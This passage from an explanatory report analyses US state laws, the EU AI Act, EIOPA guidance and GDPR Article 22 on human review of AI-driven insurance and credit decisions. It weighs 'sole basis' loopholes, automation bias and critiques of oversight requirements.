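States have gone further in health insurance, where a wrong refusal can delay treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. The law also requires any AI tool used in these reviews to draw on the patient's own clinical information, rather than only on data about a group.

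Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial that involves medical judgement. The director must exercise independent judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether a colleague or a computer.

Connecticut requires a person to review every adverse decision under its state employee health plan and a related plan, which together serve more than 270,000 people. The state comptroller said insurers can't use AI as the "sole basis" for reducing a payment or changing a billing code without a human review. The state also requires audits of the AI systems' accuracy, according to WSHU's *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (2026).

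#### Why "sole basis" is a weak test

If software recommends 1,000 denials and a doctor signs them all without opening a file, the insurer can argue that the AI was not the sole basis for any denial, because a doctor approved each one. A regulator would have to show that the doctor did not actually review the cases, and nothing in the decision itself would show this. Cigna's batches of signed denials raised the same problem.

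The wording is also weak when the doctor is careful. A doctor who reads an AI summary that omits an important scan still makes a real judgement, but every fact behind it came from the software. And a rule about the final decision doesn't cover the earlier choice of which requests go to a doctor.

California's wording is stronger than a rule that only bans relying solely on AI, because it names evidence the professional has to consider. A doctor who never opened the patient's history has not met that requirement, and the insurer's computer logs can show whether the file was open and for how long. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is also stronger than such a ban, but it is harder to check because a doctor can agree with the software for good or bad reasons. Connecticut's accuracy audits may protect patients better than its "sole basis" rule if the auditors compare decisions with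 the original medical records.

None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A doctor could open every file, consider everything in it and still approve many wrong denials.

### Correction, reconsideration and a way to stop

On 19 November 2026, Colorado adopted rules for automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including in lending, loan servicing and debt collection. A company must tell people more about an adverse decision within 30 days. They can then ask to see the personal data behind it, correct anything inaccurate and request a meaningful human review, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains. Correcting the data before the review gives the reviewer a much better chance of reaching the right answer than rereading the same faulty file would.

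The company can refuse a human review that would not be commercially reasonable, given the possible harm, cost, technical difficulty and available staff, but must support the refusal with specific evidence. This exception could allow companies to refuse reviews of small losses that affect thousands of people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

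Connecticut may soon require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. Ongoing testing could reveal drift or a broken data feed, if the tests use live input data. A stop mechanism matters most for agentic systems that can pay a claim or cancel a policy. It would not help Anna, because the system that scored her house did what the insurer had authorised.

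Lenders face similar questions. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state financial regulators, released its own framework for examining AI in September 2026. It includes sample questions, lists of documents to request and guidance on agentic and third-party AI, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). Michigan's financial regulator also sets a standard for the decisions themselves, saying in a January 2026 bulletin that financial companies' decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. If a lender refused someone because of a stranger's debt, the decision would be inaccurate even if the lender had a good written AI program.

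### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Insurance is only partly on the list.

| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Selecting job applicants | Yes |
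| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Underwriting home or car insurance | No |
| Handling home or car insurance claims | No |

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. One example in the Act's introductory text is turning unstructured data into structured data. Many insurers use language models for this, and a figure misread at this step can become an input error. The exemption may be sensible for a tool that sorts letters, but one that extracts a diagnosis for a life insurance model can determine the outcome without making a recommendation.

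Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this. In the experiments with warnings, people who knew that an AI made mistakes still followed many of them.

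Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a company to measure how many wrong outputs those people catch, so NAIC's request for evidence goes further on this point, although it is an optional question.

Article 26 also requires a company that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. This would rule out using a model trained on adults to score children. The requirement applies less clearly to a single wrong fact. In life insurance, for example, an applicant's blood pressure is relevant, and the insurer's records as a whole may represent its customers well, even if one applicant's file contains someone else's reading.

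The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses in the table until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should check the Act's current text before planning around either date.

#### Insurance outside the high-risk list

If Anna lived in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not cover her home insurance, but existing insurance law would. In an August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision, explained to national supervisors how that law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk.

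Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls on data governance, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and accuracy to the risk. A system that turns down homeowners needs more controls than one that sorts post. This flexibility makes sense for such varied uses, but insurers have to judge for themselves how much checking is enough, and a supervisor may later disagree.

Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) summarises an April 2026 letter in which EIOPA warned that the AI Act might overlap or conflict with existing insurance rules. EIOPA also warned that supervision could be inconsistent if countries assigned it to new authorities. Two authorities could then ask an insurer that sells both life and home cover for different evidence about the same team of reviewers.

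### Decisions made solely by a machine

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to addressing the problem in Anna's file. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people the right to have wrong data corrected. These duties apply to home insurers and banks alike, whether or not they use AI.

Article 22 adds a right not to face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if that decision is based solely on automated processing. A company can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

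The word "solely" creates the same loophole as "sole basis". European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidance adopted in 2018, which says human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court further limited how firms can avoid Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would be answerable under Article 22, because the bureau could say the lender had made the decision,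 and the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The ruling is based on how much influence a score has, not on who signs the letter, so it addresses one of the main weaknesses of a "sole basis" rule. The same reasoning might apply to an outside company whose roof scores largely determine whom an insurer accepts, depending on the facts. It is also unclear how much influence is enough. An override rate of 1% could be fairly good evidence that an insurer draws strongly on the score, though it would be a poor measure of whether the insurer's reviewers catch errors.

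### Can a rule on human oversight do harm?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many of these rules rest on the mistaken assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that share this assumption. They restrict fully automated decisions, require human discretion or demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues from experiments and case studies that people mostly can't correct algorithms' errors reliably.

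If he is right, an oversight rule may be worse than no rule. An agency can promise that an official will check the output, and so adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise defend. The promise reassures the public without improving the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who may have had neither the time nor the information to catch the error.

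Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

Experimental evidence supports much of this, but not a general claim that people can't correct algorithms. The Allegheny County call workers could open the original records, so they noticed many scores that were too low. Radiologists and fact-checkers also contributed information that an AI lacked. Green's demand for evidence still holds, since an agency with reviewers like the call workers should be able to show that they help.

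His remedy is harder to apply to insurers, because he wrote about governments, and voters don't approve a private company's software. A regulator could still require an insurer to test its reviewers before citing them as a safeguard. These tests would add cost and delay, and the insurer would have to repeat them, because people may behave differently in a trial than after a year of routine work.

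The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, is more hopeful. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it also rejects the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe, so it sets out the conditions under which oversight can work. Reviewers need to understand both the system and the case. They also need the power to intervene, and an employer that gives them the time, training and freedom to use it.

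These conditions would help an insurer identify a bad process. Anna's underwriter can't understand the case without Anna's own answer and the date of the photograph, so the insurer should not count that review as a safeguard, however careful the underwriter is. But reviewers who meet every condition may still miss most errors or override too many correct outputs. The insurer can find out which cases they get wrong only by testing their decisions. If it finds that they fail in either way, it has to change the process or stop presenting the review as protection for its customers.
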